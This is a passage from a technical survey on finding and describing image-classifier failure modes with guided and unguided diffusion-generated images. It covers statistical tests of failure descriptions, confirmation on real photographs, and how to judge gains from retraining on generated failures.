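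Editing can also make the labels wrong. When the researchers used LANCE to add fluid to the lungs, the overlap between the better network's outlines and the original ones fell from 95.5 to about 80, apparently because LANCE had moved the lung borders. With RadEdit, it fell only to 93.9. The researchers used an automatic filter to discard images that hadn't changed as the text described, but they warn that it doesn't detect the artefacts that LANCE and DiffEdit introduce.

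The method also works for guided failures. If a tester suspects that snow caused the "snowplough" answer, they can make one edit that removes only the snow and another of about the same size that changes something irrelevant, such as a distant building. If only the first edit restores the right answer, the snow probably matters. Adding snow to a real photograph of a bus is a stronger test, because the rest of the picture came from a camera.

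HyNeA, described by Weissl and colleagues, comes close to producing such pairs automatically. Because it penalises every changed pixel, the images before and after the search have the same decoder texture and much the same content. But the search determines what changes, so the pair doesn't isolate a feature chosen in advance. The changes may also contain some adversarial signal.

### What transfer to other classifiers shows

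Transfer is the share of images generated against one classifier that other classifiers also misclassify. Yu and colleagues used RiskyDiff to generate images against a ResNet-50 and tested them on three other networks for each dataset.

| Dataset | Error rate of the ResNet-50 | Error rates of the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 61.0–62.5% |
| ImageNet | 71.5% | 39.0–42.6% |
| PACS | 56.9% | 30.7–46.8% |
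| NICO++ | 40.2% | 6.4–12.7% |

These figures are hard to interpret without an unguided baseline for each network. On NICO++, the nearest substitute is the ResNet-50's error rate of 6.9% with almost no guidance. If the other networks have similar baselines, guidance raised their error rates by at most about 6 points, compared with 33 points for the ResNet-50. All three also did better on these images than on real photographs, where they got 14 to 17.5% wrong. Almost all of the effect of guidance on NICO++ was therefore specific to the ResNet-50.

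For ImageNet, the baseline is much less certain. Collins and colleagues' unguided images, from Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced error rates of 22.5 to 29.7% on three ordinary classifiers. At that baseline, more than half of RiskyDiff's 39 to 43% would have occurred without guidance. But Yu and colleagues also tested AdvDiff, an earlier guided method with a different generator, and its images fooled the same three networks only 6 to 8% of the time. The baseline varies a lot between generators, so researchers have to measure it in each experiment.

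A fairer measure compares the increases that guidance causes:

$$\text{excess transfer} = \frac{e^{\text{other}}_{\text{guided}} - e^{\text{other}}_{\text{unguided}}}{e^{\text{test}}_{\text{guided}} - e^{\text{test}}_{\text{unguided}}},$$

where "test" is the classifier under test and "other" is the second classifier. Collins and colleagues' results are complete enough to calculate this for images made against a ResNet-50. The first row uses AutoAttack, a standard collection of methods for finding pixel perturbations.

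| Method | Excess transfer to Inception-v3 | Excess transfer to a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 2% | 1% |
| Plain classifier guidance | 17% | 10% |
| NatADiff, similar classes | 53% | 32% |

Pure perturbations hardly transfer, so testers can use them as a reference point. On NICO++, RiskyDiff's excess transfer is roughly 17%, 5% and zero for the three networks, similar to that of plain guidance. Adversarial signal is a likely explanation, since RiskyDiff, unlike NatADiff, does not average the gradient over crops.

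Low transfer doesn't prove that a failure is an artefact, however, because classifiers have different real weaknesses. RadEdit's evidence of a real shortcut is that its edited X-rays fool the first pneumothorax classifier but mostly don't fool the better-trained one. The argument works because the second classifier's training gives a reason to expect it to succeed, and because neither classifier's gradient influenced the edits. Neither condition holds for a guided image that fools only a ResNet-50.

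High transfer can be misleading too. On CIFAR-100, AdvDiff's images fooled the ResNet-50 they targeted 44.1% of the time and three other networks 41.1 to 42.4% of the time, so they were only slightly harder for the target than for the others. All four networks misclassify only 21 to 23% of real test images, so the extra errors probably come from something common to all the generated images, such as unnatural texture or content that no longer matches the label.

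Classifiers trained on the same photographs may also react to an artefact in the same way, so it helps to include one with a different architecture and different training data. Agreement between two classifiers that differ in these ways is better evidence than agreement among several versions of one network, though a wrong label would affect the results of both.

### When the judging classifier is wrong

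Liu and colleagues had the same problem in reverse when they searched for inputs that made a text-to-image model leave out the object in its prompt. They used classifiers to check for the object, but most of the images that scored as failures did contain it, and the classifiers had missed it.

In a plain gradient search over Stable Diffusion 2.1's starting noise, 64.3% of searches succeeded according to the classifiers, but only 12.5% according to people. A combination of several strong networks used to check the images was still sensitive to adversarial noise and large changes of style. In a comparison of 40 searches, only 32.5% of the apparent failures were the generator's. Adding a classifier trained on outline drawings of ImageNet photographs raised that share to 77.5%.

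A search that lowers a classifier's score for an object can thus succeed by making either the generator or the classifier fail, and it tends to break whichever is easier. Most of the apparent generator failures were classifier errors, which is mildly encouraging for someone testing a classifier. But adversarial noise caused some of those errors, and the ones it caused are weak evidence of how the classifier handles photographs.

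The outline classifier could also serve as a control when testing an ordinary classifier. If it recognises a generated bus that the ordinary classifier gets wrong, the shape is probably intact and the error comes from the texture, colour or style. The tester then has to find out whether real buses ever have that texture, colour or style.

### What the generator never draws

These controls reduce the risk of blaming a classifier for a generator's faults, but a classifier can also pass because the generator never produced the images it would have failed on. Liu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly showed animals from the front, and that adding "looking from below" to the prompt sometimes produced even more front views. For the difficult prompts their search found, people judged 89.5% of the images to be wrong when the prompt specified a viewpoint and 87.3% when it specified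 a part of an object, such as a paw.

Newer generators probably do better, but this kind of blind spot is especially worrying because classifiers also tend to fail on unusual viewpoints. A generator and a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may both be missing the same viewpoints.

Editing real images also has limits. Pérez-García and colleagues could not test how lung-tracing networks handle an enlarged heart, because the heart would change the shape of the lungs and make the original outlines wrong. They also note that editing works only if the text encoder represents the disease in the prompt correctly and the diffusion model captures its fine details.

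A tester can at least measure how much the search covered by having people count the images that match the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for buses on their sides, and only 12 of 200 images show one. If the classifier gets all 12 right, its true error rate on such images could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Counting all 200 images as tests would wrongly lower that limit to 1.5%. The 22% limit also applies only to the kinds of overturned bus that the generator can draw, which may be the ones the classifier finds easy. For testing viewpoints, rendered 3D models work better, because the software can turn an object to any angle.

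## Turning failed images into a description of the gap

By this stage a tester may have 60 pictures that people recognise as school buses and that pass the artefact controls, but that the classifier gets wrong. Each picture shows only that the classifier can fail on one image, and the cause could be snow, a low sun, an open door or something else in the picture.

A description such as "school buses in snow" is more useful than the failed images alone because it also covers images that nobody has generated yet. The tester can check whether the classifier makes more errors on new images of school buses in snow than on other new images of school buses. If it does, the description identifies a failure mode, and the tester can look for the conceptual gap behind it, meaning the variation of the class that the classifier has not learned.

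### Why convincing descriptions are often wrong

A tester needs to look at the successes as well as the failures. Suppose 24 of the 60 failures (40%) show snow. If 40% of the guided images that the classifier got right also show snow, the generator just draws a lot of snow. If only 10% of them do, snow is a plausible cause of the failures.

Even then, people often settle on the wrong pattern. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of 20 real photographs and describe where an object-recognition network did worse than usual. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had chosen some of the groups by searching for similar images on which the network made many errors. Other groups were random samples of errors.

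The researchers then gathered matching photographs for 136 of the students' 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object in general. Only 70 of the 136 counted as correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors.

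A description that fitted most of the pictures was no more likely to be correct. When students said that their description matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures an algorithm had grouped together, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the algorithms search for errors, they can pick out the few failures from a kind of image that the network usually classifies correctly. Steering a generator toward errors selects images in much the same way.

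Different people also see different patterns. Three students looked at each of the algorithms' groups, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. It is therefore worth collecting several descriptions of the same failures and testing each one.

### Captioning failures and generating more

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built the test into the search for a description. They used Imagen, a text-to-image model, and Flamingo, a model that can write captions. For a ResNet-50 that should recognise flies, the procedure runs as follows:

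1. **Measure the baseline.** Generate images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and record how often the classifier is wrong.
2. **Caption the failures.** Flamingo describes them in short sentences, such as "the background is blurred" and "it is on a yellow flower". The tester can group similar failures first to reduce the number of captions.
3. **Test the caption.** Generate new images from the full caption and measure the error rate again.
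4. **Shorten the caption.** Try each sentence separately, then remove adjectives, and keep a short version that still causes many errors.

A caption $z$ for class $y$ describes a failure mode if

$$P\big(f(x) \ne y \mid y, z\big) > P\big(f(x) \ne y \mid y\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer. The same comparison works for one particular wrong answer, such as "bee". The table shows the rates before and after the researchers added the caption they had found.

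| Class and added words | Any error | One particular error |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

The crayfish caption made the "chainlink fence" error about 3,700 times as common, partly because the error was originally so rare. On real ImageNet test photographs of these three classes, the network's error rates were 16%, 8% and 18%, so the generated images were easier than ordinary photographs even with the added words. The method can show that a condition makes errors more common, but its error rates are a poor estimate of those in real use.

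Some of the increase may also come from the generator. Wiles and colleagues found that Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time for unambiguous prompts. Bees are common in photographs of flowers, so a generator prompted for a fly on a flower may sometimes draw a bee. Even a few such bees would noticeably affect an error rate of 0.72%, so the labels of the failures in step 3 need to be checked too.

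The captions don't always explain the error. For one crayfish that the network called a chainlink fence, Flamingo wrote that the animal was orange, faced the camera and had two antennae, none of which explains the mistake. The search also missed a condition that causes more errors on Persian cats. When the researchers put the cats in snow, the overall error rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for a green background.

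Because this procedure does not steer the generator, the researchers had to generate 9.1 million images of ordinary Persian cats to find 20 that the network classified as snow leopards. They point out that steering could find failures much faster. A tester who steers the generator should still use unsteered images in steps 1 and 3, because steering raises the error rate whether or not the caption is right.

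### Finding the direction that separates errors from successes

A caption of a failure includes many details that also appear in the successes. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, instead look for whatever distinguishes the two. They take real validation images of one class and use CLIP to turn each into an embedding $x$. They then train a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between two groups of points, to predict whether the classifier got each image right. The machine gives each image the score

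$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Images with negative scores resemble those the classifier gets wrong. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so moving in the opposite direction to $w$ leads toward harder images.

CLIP places text in the same space as images, so the researchers can also score captions. They write a list of candidates, such as "a photo of a cat on grass", and subtract the embedding $r$ of a generic caption, "a photo of a cat", from the embedding $c$ of each candidate:

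$$d_c = \frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|}.$$

The caption with the lowest $h(d_c)$ becomes the description of the failures. In a toy example with two-number embeddings, let $w = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $b = 0$. The generic caption is $(1, 0)$, "cat on grass" is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "cat indoors" is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Scored directly, the two specific captions get 0.28 and 1.00, so both look easy, largely because of what they share with the generic caption. After subtracting the generic caption and scaling to unit length, they get −0.82 and 0.32, which identifies grass as the harder setting.

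Jain and colleagues first tested the method on weaknesses they had created themselves. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed most of the training images of one subclass from each of 20 groups, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The top-ranked caption named the right subclass in 80% of the groups, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five candidates.

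On chest X-rays, where no weakness had been planted, the method found a pattern that a general captioning model could easily describe badly. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the flagged images looked blurrier and darker. Many were anterior–posterior (AP) views, in which the X-rays enter through the chest. The usual posterior–anterior view is clearer, but the patient must be well enough to stand. Based on the reported shares, the classifier's error rate is about 18% for AP views and 9% for the others.

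"AP view" accurately describes a failure mode, but it doesn't identify the conceptual gap behind it. The classifier may treat the view as a sign of illness, or it may do worse on blurry images. A radiologist could suggest X-rays that would distinguish the two explanations, such as sharp AP views.

The method finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second weakness or blend two together. It also can't choose a caption outside the candidate list. A tester could apply the method to generated images, but should train the separator on guided failures and guided successes. If the successes were unguided, the separator might learn to recognise the guidance instead of the cause of the errors.

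### Longtail Introspection

Hayden and colleagues developed a way to describe the images from Longtail Guidance without a list of candidate captions. They call it Longtail Introspection, and tested it on Flowers:

1. LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model, describes 100 guided images of each class in detail. It also describes a set of comparison images.
2. BERT, a language model, turns every token (a word or part of a word) in the descriptions into an embedding.
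3. For each token from the guided images, the researchers find the most similar token from the comparison images. With $u$ as the first token's embedding and $C$ as the set of comparison embeddings, its novelty is
$$1 - \max_{v \in C} \cos(u, v).$$
The most novel tokens become keywords.
4. They keep the 40 descriptions per class with the most novel keywords.
5. GPT-4o condenses each description and its keywords into one sentence that starts with "A photo of".
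6. The diffusion model generates new images from these sentences, without any guidance.

One of the resulting prompts describes a sweet pea with a single green leaf and a bud that is just opening. If the training photographs mostly show open flowers, a classifier could easily fail on such a plant. Another describes red ginger with slightly damaged leaves.

The researchers trained the classifier on the new images to test whether the prompts capture anything useful. The table also includes two results from their main comparison. RandAugment is a standard method that randomly distorts the real training photographs.

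| Training images added | Accuracy on Flowers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.1% |
| Images from manually written prompts | 78.8% |
| Images from introspection prompts | 84.3% |
| Real photographs distorted by RandAugment | 83.8% |
| Guided images | 90.9% |

With 1,632 validation images, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the 5.5-point advantage over manual prompts is too large to attribute to the choice of validation images. The introspection prompts also recovered about 60% of the improvement from the guided images, so the text preserved some of what makes those images useful for training.

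### What the Flowers result supports

The manual prompts were a weak baseline. Each combined one of five nouns with one of eight adjectives. Four of the nouns were "oil painting", "cartoon", "sketch" and "pencil sketch", and the adjectives included "solarized" and "posterized". The introspection prompts all described photographs, like those in the validation set. Some of the 5.5 points may come from that difference, and RandAugment did almost as well as introspection without generating any images.

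A fairer control would put descriptions of unguided images through the same steps. GPT-4o would then write prompts that were just as detailed and varied but not based on the classifier's weaknesses. Hayden and colleagues did not include this control, so their result can't distinguish the effect of the guidance from the effect of detailed prompts.

It is also unclear which images the keywords were compared with to judge their novelty. The main text describes real training images, while the appendix describes 100 unguided generated images per class. If the images were real, a keyword could reflect something the generator adds even without guidance, such as dew on petals. A comparison with unguided images would make it more likely that the keyword reflects the guidance.

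In either case, the novelty score doesn't use the classifier's answers. The procedure describes guided images whether or not the classifier got them wrong, and some token will always be the most novel, even if the two sets of images are equivalent. The keywords included "satin", from satin-like petals, and "ether", probably a fragment of "ethereal". The researchers acknowledge that some keywords mean little and suggest scanning the whole list for themes. A tester could estimate how much novelty arises by chance by splitting the unguided images in half and comparing the halves with the same procedure.

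The experiment therefore shows that the prompts together produce useful training images. The researchers did not measure the classifier's error rate on each description, so the result does not establish that opening buds or damaged leaves are gaps in what the classifier has learned.

### Newer vision-language models

More capable models write more fluent descriptions, but the patterns they describe can still be uninformative. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average CLIP embedding of each class to make the surroundings in real test images stand out, then grouped the images by those surroundings. They had GPT-5 mini describe ten images from each group in five words or short phrases.

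For a dog breed classifier, the researchers checked the first words of the descriptions by hand and found that they fitted 79 to 100% of the images in a group. The classifier was right on 90% of images overall but only 71% in one group, which GPT-5 mini described as having cluttered backgrounds and low resolution or blur.

That group had 14 images, so 71% accuracy means four errors. A classifier with 90% accuracy would make at least four errors in 14 images about 4% of the time. With nine groups, the chance that at least one would look this bad is about one in three. Also, more than half of the test images belonged to no group.

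The method did better at finding large problems that the researchers had introduced. They added artificial snow, rain, blur, bars or blacked-out areas to the images, which cut accuracy to 38%. GPT-5 mini's descriptions included "vertical occlusion" and "blur", but it also described one group as "indoor" when many of the images in that group were not.

The descriptions were much less useful for military vehicles. In frames from three videos of the war in Ukraine, the worst group had 44% accuracy and was described as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". This description doesn't specify which colour or angle causes trouble, so nobody could use it to decide whether a new image matches. It also omits the group's obvious feature, poor video quality. Alblas and colleagues suggest that the vision-language models had seen fewer military vehicles in training, and that the vehicles' surroundings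 varied too little.

A description is testable only if two people can agree on whether a new image fits it. "Lighting" fails this requirement, while "the sun is behind the bus" probably meets it. When the important differences are technical, as with X-ray views, specialists should write or revise the descriptions.

Some recent methods start with hypotheses instead of groups. This helps because groups formed first and described afterwards often lack a clear common theme, as *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose conditions under which an object detector might fail, a vision-language model to find objects that match, and a statistical analysis to check whether errors increase under those conditions. Its benchmark contains failure groups defined by experts.

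### Testing a description on fresh images

Suppose a tester suspects that falling snow makes the classifier mislabel school buses. The tester generates 100 new unguided images from "a photo of a school bus in falling snow" and 100 from "a photo of a school bus". People check the labels and replace any image that doesn't show a bus, any image in the first set that has no snow, and any image in the second set that does.

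In this invented example, the classifier makes 28 errors on the buses in snow and 9 on the others. With $n$ images in each set and an average error rate $\bar p$ of 18.5%, a standard test for the difference between two proportions gives

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.28 - 0.09}{0.055} \approx 3.46.$$

This corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.0005, meaning that if snow made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 5 of every 10,000 such experiments. The estimated increase is 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 29.

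That is strong evidence if snow was the only description the tester tried. But a language model can easily produce 200 descriptions. If none of them mattered, testing each at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still produce about ten false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and the snow result does not meet the corrected threshold of $0.05/200 = 0.00025$.

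The tester has several ways to proceed:

- **Test again with new images.** The tester can use the first round only to pick the ten best descriptions. The threshold for a second round is then $0.05/10 = 0.005$, which another result of 28 against 9 would pass easily. The second round must not reuse any images from the first, because the tester chose the descriptions for doing well on those.
- **Use more images.** With 200 images in each set and the same error rates, the p-value would be about 0.000001.
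- **Accept a few false discoveries.** The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions. At a limit of 5%, the snow result would pass if at least two other descriptions had p-values as small.

Wiles and colleagues formally tested two descriptions, flies on flowers and crayfish in nets. They repeated the measurement ten times for each caption and compared the failure rates with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only their ranks. The p-values were 0.00015 and 0.00006. The researchers chose these two cases because they had higher failure rates, but both results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 300 descriptions.

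If a description has several parts, the tester should try them separately and together, because a combination can cause failures even when no single part does, as with the orange minivan in snow.

### Confirming the description on real photographs

A significant result on generated images shows that the classifier has trouble with snow as this generator renders it. The tester needs photographs to find out whether real snow also causes trouble.

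**Retrieval.** Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photographs in their dataset by similarity to each description. Web searches and large collections of captioned images can supply more photographs. The tester should not use the classifier's answers to choose them, because that would bring back the selection problem that made the description uncertain.

**Labelling.** People should then use written criteria to decide which photographs show both the class and the attribute, without seeing the classifier's prediction. Johnson and colleagues labelled up to 40 matching photographs per description and required at least 15. They could not find enough for 44 of the 180 descriptions, even though these concerned everyday objects such as trains and broccoli.

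The comparison photographs should show the same class, come from the same source and differ as little as possible apart from the attribute being tested. Johnson and colleagues compared each group with the 100 photographs that best matched the plain class name. Those are probably typical, easy views, so almost any unusual group would look harder. For buses in snow, a better comparison would be buses on similar roads without snow, photographed from similar distances and angles.

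If the classifier made 17 errors on 60 buses in snow and 6 on 60 matched buses, the p-value would be about 0.01. This would be enough to confirm one description chosen in advance, but not to screen a long list.

Wiles and colleagues found mixed evidence in real photographs. They first used Google Image Search to find 30 photographs for each query. The number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to two when the flies were on flowers, and the number of crayfish classified as chainlink fences rose from zero to four when the crayfish were in nets. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but neither is convincing, since Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives p-values of about 0.49 and 0.11.

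They then downloaded up to 100 photographs per query for 36 more pairs of classes and tested five ResNet-50s. The error they were looking for occurred in only six of the 36 pairs, and it became more common in all six when they added the condition. It never occurred in the other 30, with or without the condition. The table shows how often the error occurred before and after the change.

| Class, condition and wrong answer | Generated images | Real photographs |
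|---|---|---|
| Jeep, parked in snow: snowplough | 0.3% → 17.9% | 5.8% → 21.9% |
| Robin, flying: hummingbird | 0.003% → 7.4% | 1.1% → 10.3% |
| Lighter, with a flame: candle | 5.4% → 41.7% | 0.7% → 2.6% |
| Feather boa, white and fluffy: Maltese dog | 4.6% → 41.7% | 0% → 0% |

The jeep result is the strongest. If each query returned 100 independent photographs, its p-value would be about 0.001, just small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests. The robin result would not pass. However, the researchers downloaded these photographs automatically, and a search for jeeps in snow may well return some jeeps with ploughs attached. Ruling that out would require looking at the photographs.

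The error rate on generated feather boas didn't carry over to photographs. The classifier mistook 42% of the generated white, fluffy boas for dogs, but made no such error on a hundred photographs found by search. That would be very unlikely if the error rate were the same for real boas. The search may have returned the wrong photographs, or the generator may have drawn boas that looked unusually like dogs.

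Finding no errors in the photographs means much less when the errors were rare even on generated images. With no errors in 100 photographs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and many of the error rates on generated images were below that. A tester who can't find enough photographs of a condition may have to take new ones, and the description remains a hypothesis until then.

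## Retraining on generated failures and reporting the results

Once testers know which kinds of images a classifier gets wrong, they can add images of those kinds to its training data. This often raises accuracy on real photographs. But the gain can come from things like extra training or the general variety of the new images, rather than from a correct diagnosis.

### The repair loop

The usual procedure is a loop:

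1. **Generate.** Freeze the classifier and steer the generator toward images with high hardness scores.
2. **Add.** Put the images into the training set, with the intended class as the label.
3. **Fine-tune.** Continue training the classifier on the real and generated images together.
4. **Repeat.** Generate new images against the updated classifier, whose weaknesses may have changed.

Hayden and colleagues ran this loop throughout training. For Flowers, after every five passes through the training data (epochs), they generated as many new images as there were real ones, so after 100 epochs they had added 20 generated images for every real one. Spreading the generation out worked better than generating everything at the start, perhaps because different images become hard as the classifier learns. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues instead generated new images whenever the classifier stopped improving.

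Further rounds helped little. Average accuracy on four datasets was 82.4% after 100 epochs, 83.3% after 200 and still 83.3% after 300, although Hayden and colleagues kept adding images. Even the 0.9-point gain may come partly from longer training, since they don't report a run that kept training without new images. *RePair* (2026), which uses a similar loop for matching images with captions, also reports diminishing returns and suggests stopping when a round's improvement falls below a chosen threshold.

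Repeated rounds can also fit the classifier to the data that guide the search. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem for a driving model by using a development set to decide what to generate next and a sealed test set for the final results. The researchers group driving scenarios by time to collision and generate more from the groups with higher failure rates. They count any rate below 5% as 5%, so the model still gets some practice on cases it already handles well. If the model fails 40%, 20%, 10% and 2% of the time in four groups, those groups get about 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of the new scenarios.

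### Results on real photographs

Hayden and colleagues added 24 generated images per class, 24,000 in total, to the ImageNet-LT training data of a vision transformer. The guided images in this table come from the Epistemic Head.

| Training data | Classes with 100 or more real images | Classes with 20–99 | Classes with 5–19 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 72.7% | 56.6% | 40.4% | 60.6% |
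| With unguided images | 71.8% | 58.1% | 44.3% | 61.5% |
| With guided images | 71.4% | 57.7% | 50.0% | 61.9% |

The rarest classes gained 9.6 points, 5.7 more than they gained with unguided images. The most common classes lost about a point. Overall, guided images were only 0.4 points better than unguided ones, which is about the standard error for 20,000 validation images. Reporting only the overall figure would hide both the large gain in the rarest classes and the small loss in the most common ones.

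The researchers also fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes, adding 1,000 generated images per class. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, rose from 8.7% to about 22% with guided images, to 11.2% with unguided images, and to 12.1% with images from Dream-ID, the best competing method. This is good evidence that the guided images helped the network classify difficult photographs, although it still misclassified more than three quarters of them.

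Yu and colleagues retrained classifiers on images from RiskyDiff and several other methods. The table shows their results for a DenseNet-121. Mixup is a standard technique that blends pairs of real training images, and Stable unCLIP is RiskyDiff's generator without steering.

| Added images | NICO++, familiar settings | NICO++, new settings | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 69.0% | 79.1% |
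| Mixup | 84.1% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Unguided Stable unCLIP | 82.9% | 69.6% | 79.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | 81.4% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| AdvDiff | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.0% |
| RiskyDiff | 85.9% | 72.7% | 79.8% |

On NICO++, RiskyDiff's images helped much more than unguided ones. On CIFAR-100, the difference was 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between training runs. The gain in familiar settings may also be inflated. RiskyDiff uses validation images to choose what to generate, and Yu and colleagues measured accuracy in familiar settings on a held-out validation set, which may include some of the same images. The test on new settings avoids this problem.

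Retraining on AdvDiff's images lowered accuracy in familiar settings by 4.6 points. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to label noise: many images no longer showed their intended class. Their example pictures support this, since some of the rival methods' "cats" don't look like cats. But they did not count the wrong labels, and unnatural textures could also have lowered accuracy. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people remove the mislabelled images, then retrain on the rest. If accuracy stayed low, label noise would not be the main cause.

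Other recent results are also mixed. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found limited gains on images of trauma injuries. Even hand-picked generated examples were easier to separate into classes than real ones, so they may have added little to what the classifier had already learned. Steering the generator could help. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) reports consistent improvements from steering with a score based on the classifier, while several rival methods sometimes did worse than training on the original images alone.

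### What a gain proves

Better accuracy on real test images shows that the added images were useful on average. To find out whether guiding the generator toward hard images made them useful, a tester needs to train a second classifier on an equal number of unguided images. The prompt, generation schedule and amount of training should be the same in both cases.

Hayden and colleagues' main comparison doesn't meet this standard. Only the unguided images came from the manual prompts, which include cartoons and sketches, and only those images were generated all at once. On Pets, the unguided images gave 57.9% accuracy and the best guided ones 82.0%. But in the sweep of guidance weights, even a weight of 1 gave 76 to 79%. Such weak guidance probably changes the images only slightly, so most of the 24-point difference may come from the prompts and the timing of generation.

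The amount of training matters because a larger training set means more optimiser steps (updates to the classifier's weights) per epoch. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, compared four kinds of generator, each trained only on the classifier's own training set. Adding generated images sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Ordinary transformations of real images, such as crops and rotations, achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of optimiser steps.

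Kua and Song also derived an upper bound on how far a classifier's error can lie above the lowest error possible for its type. Up to constant factors, two of its terms are

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)\,n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of real images, $\alpha$ is the number of generated images per real one, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any event. Adding images shrinks the second term but increases the weight on $d$, which reaches about 1.9 with 20 generated images per real one. Steering is likely to increase $d$, since it deliberately makes hard images more common than they are in reality. The bound can't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall, but it shows why a larger number of generated images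 is not automatically better.

Images from a text-to-image model also draw on the model's own training data, some of which a tester could use directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with relevant photographs retrieved from its training set, LAION-2B. The photographs were at least as useful on every task. The generated images weren't steered toward a classifier's errors, and steered ones might do better, but retrieved photographs are a good additional control.

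Even a well-controlled gain from guided images doesn't confirm a particular diagnosis. Images made from Longtail Introspection's descriptions improved accuracy on Flowers without showing that any single description was right. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, came closer to testing a diagnosis. They suspected classifiers fail when objects appear against unusual backgrounds. ChatGPT listed unlikely backgrounds for each class, and CLIP picked the one that best matched each misclassified photograph. The researchers generated images with the most frequently picked backgrounds and retrained only the classifier's output layer. Their control used images generated from the class name alone.

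They then tested the classifiers on other photographs that the original versions had got wrong. EfficientNet-B4 now classified 20.7% of them correctly, compared with 9.6% in the control. Chegini and Feizi conclude from such results that more than a fifth of the errors come from wrong associations with backgrounds. But the control, which used no background information, corrected almost half as many errors, so the share is probably smaller.

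A test set made up only of a classifier's past failures also can't reveal new mistakes on images it used to get right. After retraining, EfficientNet-B4's accuracy on ordinary test images rose only from 77.0% to 77.8%. If it had corrected 20.7% of its errors on these images too, accuracy would have risen by 4.8 points. It therefore probably began to misclassify about 4% of the images.

A stricter test of a diagnosis compares improvement on the described kind of image with improvement elsewhere. Suppose a tester thinks that snow causes errors on school buses. The tester trains one version of the classifier on 500 generated buses in snow and another on 500 ordinary generated buses, then tests both on 200 real photographs of each kind:

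| Added images | Error rate on real buses in snow | Error rate on other real buses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 10% |
| Ordinary generated buses | 25% | 9% |
| Generated buses in snow | 12% | 9% |

In this invented example, the snow images reduce errors on snowy photographs by 13 points more than the ordinary images do, and make no difference on other photographs. The tester would expect this result if the classifier had not learned to recognise buses in snow. If both columns had improved equally, the snow images would have been useful, but the result would not have supported the diagnosis.

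### Why error rates on guided images don't apply to deployment

A classifier that gets 40% of guided images wrong may get far fewer real inputs wrong, because the search deliberately makes failures common. In principle, a tester can undo this by giving less weight to the images that guidance favours. If guidance multiplied each image's probability by $e^{w h(x)}$, where $h$ is the hardness score and $w$ is the guidance weight, the corrected error rate is

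$$\hat e = \frac{\sum_i e^{-w h(x_i)}\, m_i}{\sum_i e^{-w h(x_i)}},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the classifier gets image $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, guidance with a loss score raised the share of hard buses from 5% to 32%. Suppose the classifier gets all the hard buses wrong and all the easy ones right. At $w = 1$, each image's weight is its correct-class probability, which is 0.1 for hard buses and 0.9 for easy ones. The corrected error rate is

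$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.1}{0.32 \times 0.1 + 0.68 \times 0.9} \approx 5\%.$$

This recovers the error rate on the generator's unguided images, which the tester could have measured by generating some. The error rate in use can differ, and is 0.1% if only one real bus in a thousand is hard. Correcting for the difference would require knowing how much more or less likely each image is to occur in reality than to come from the generator, and nobody can calculate this for photographs.

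Practical samplers don't reach the ideal distribution either. If guidance produced 20% hard buses instead of 32%, the same formula would give 2.7%, which is wrong even as the rate among the generator's own images.

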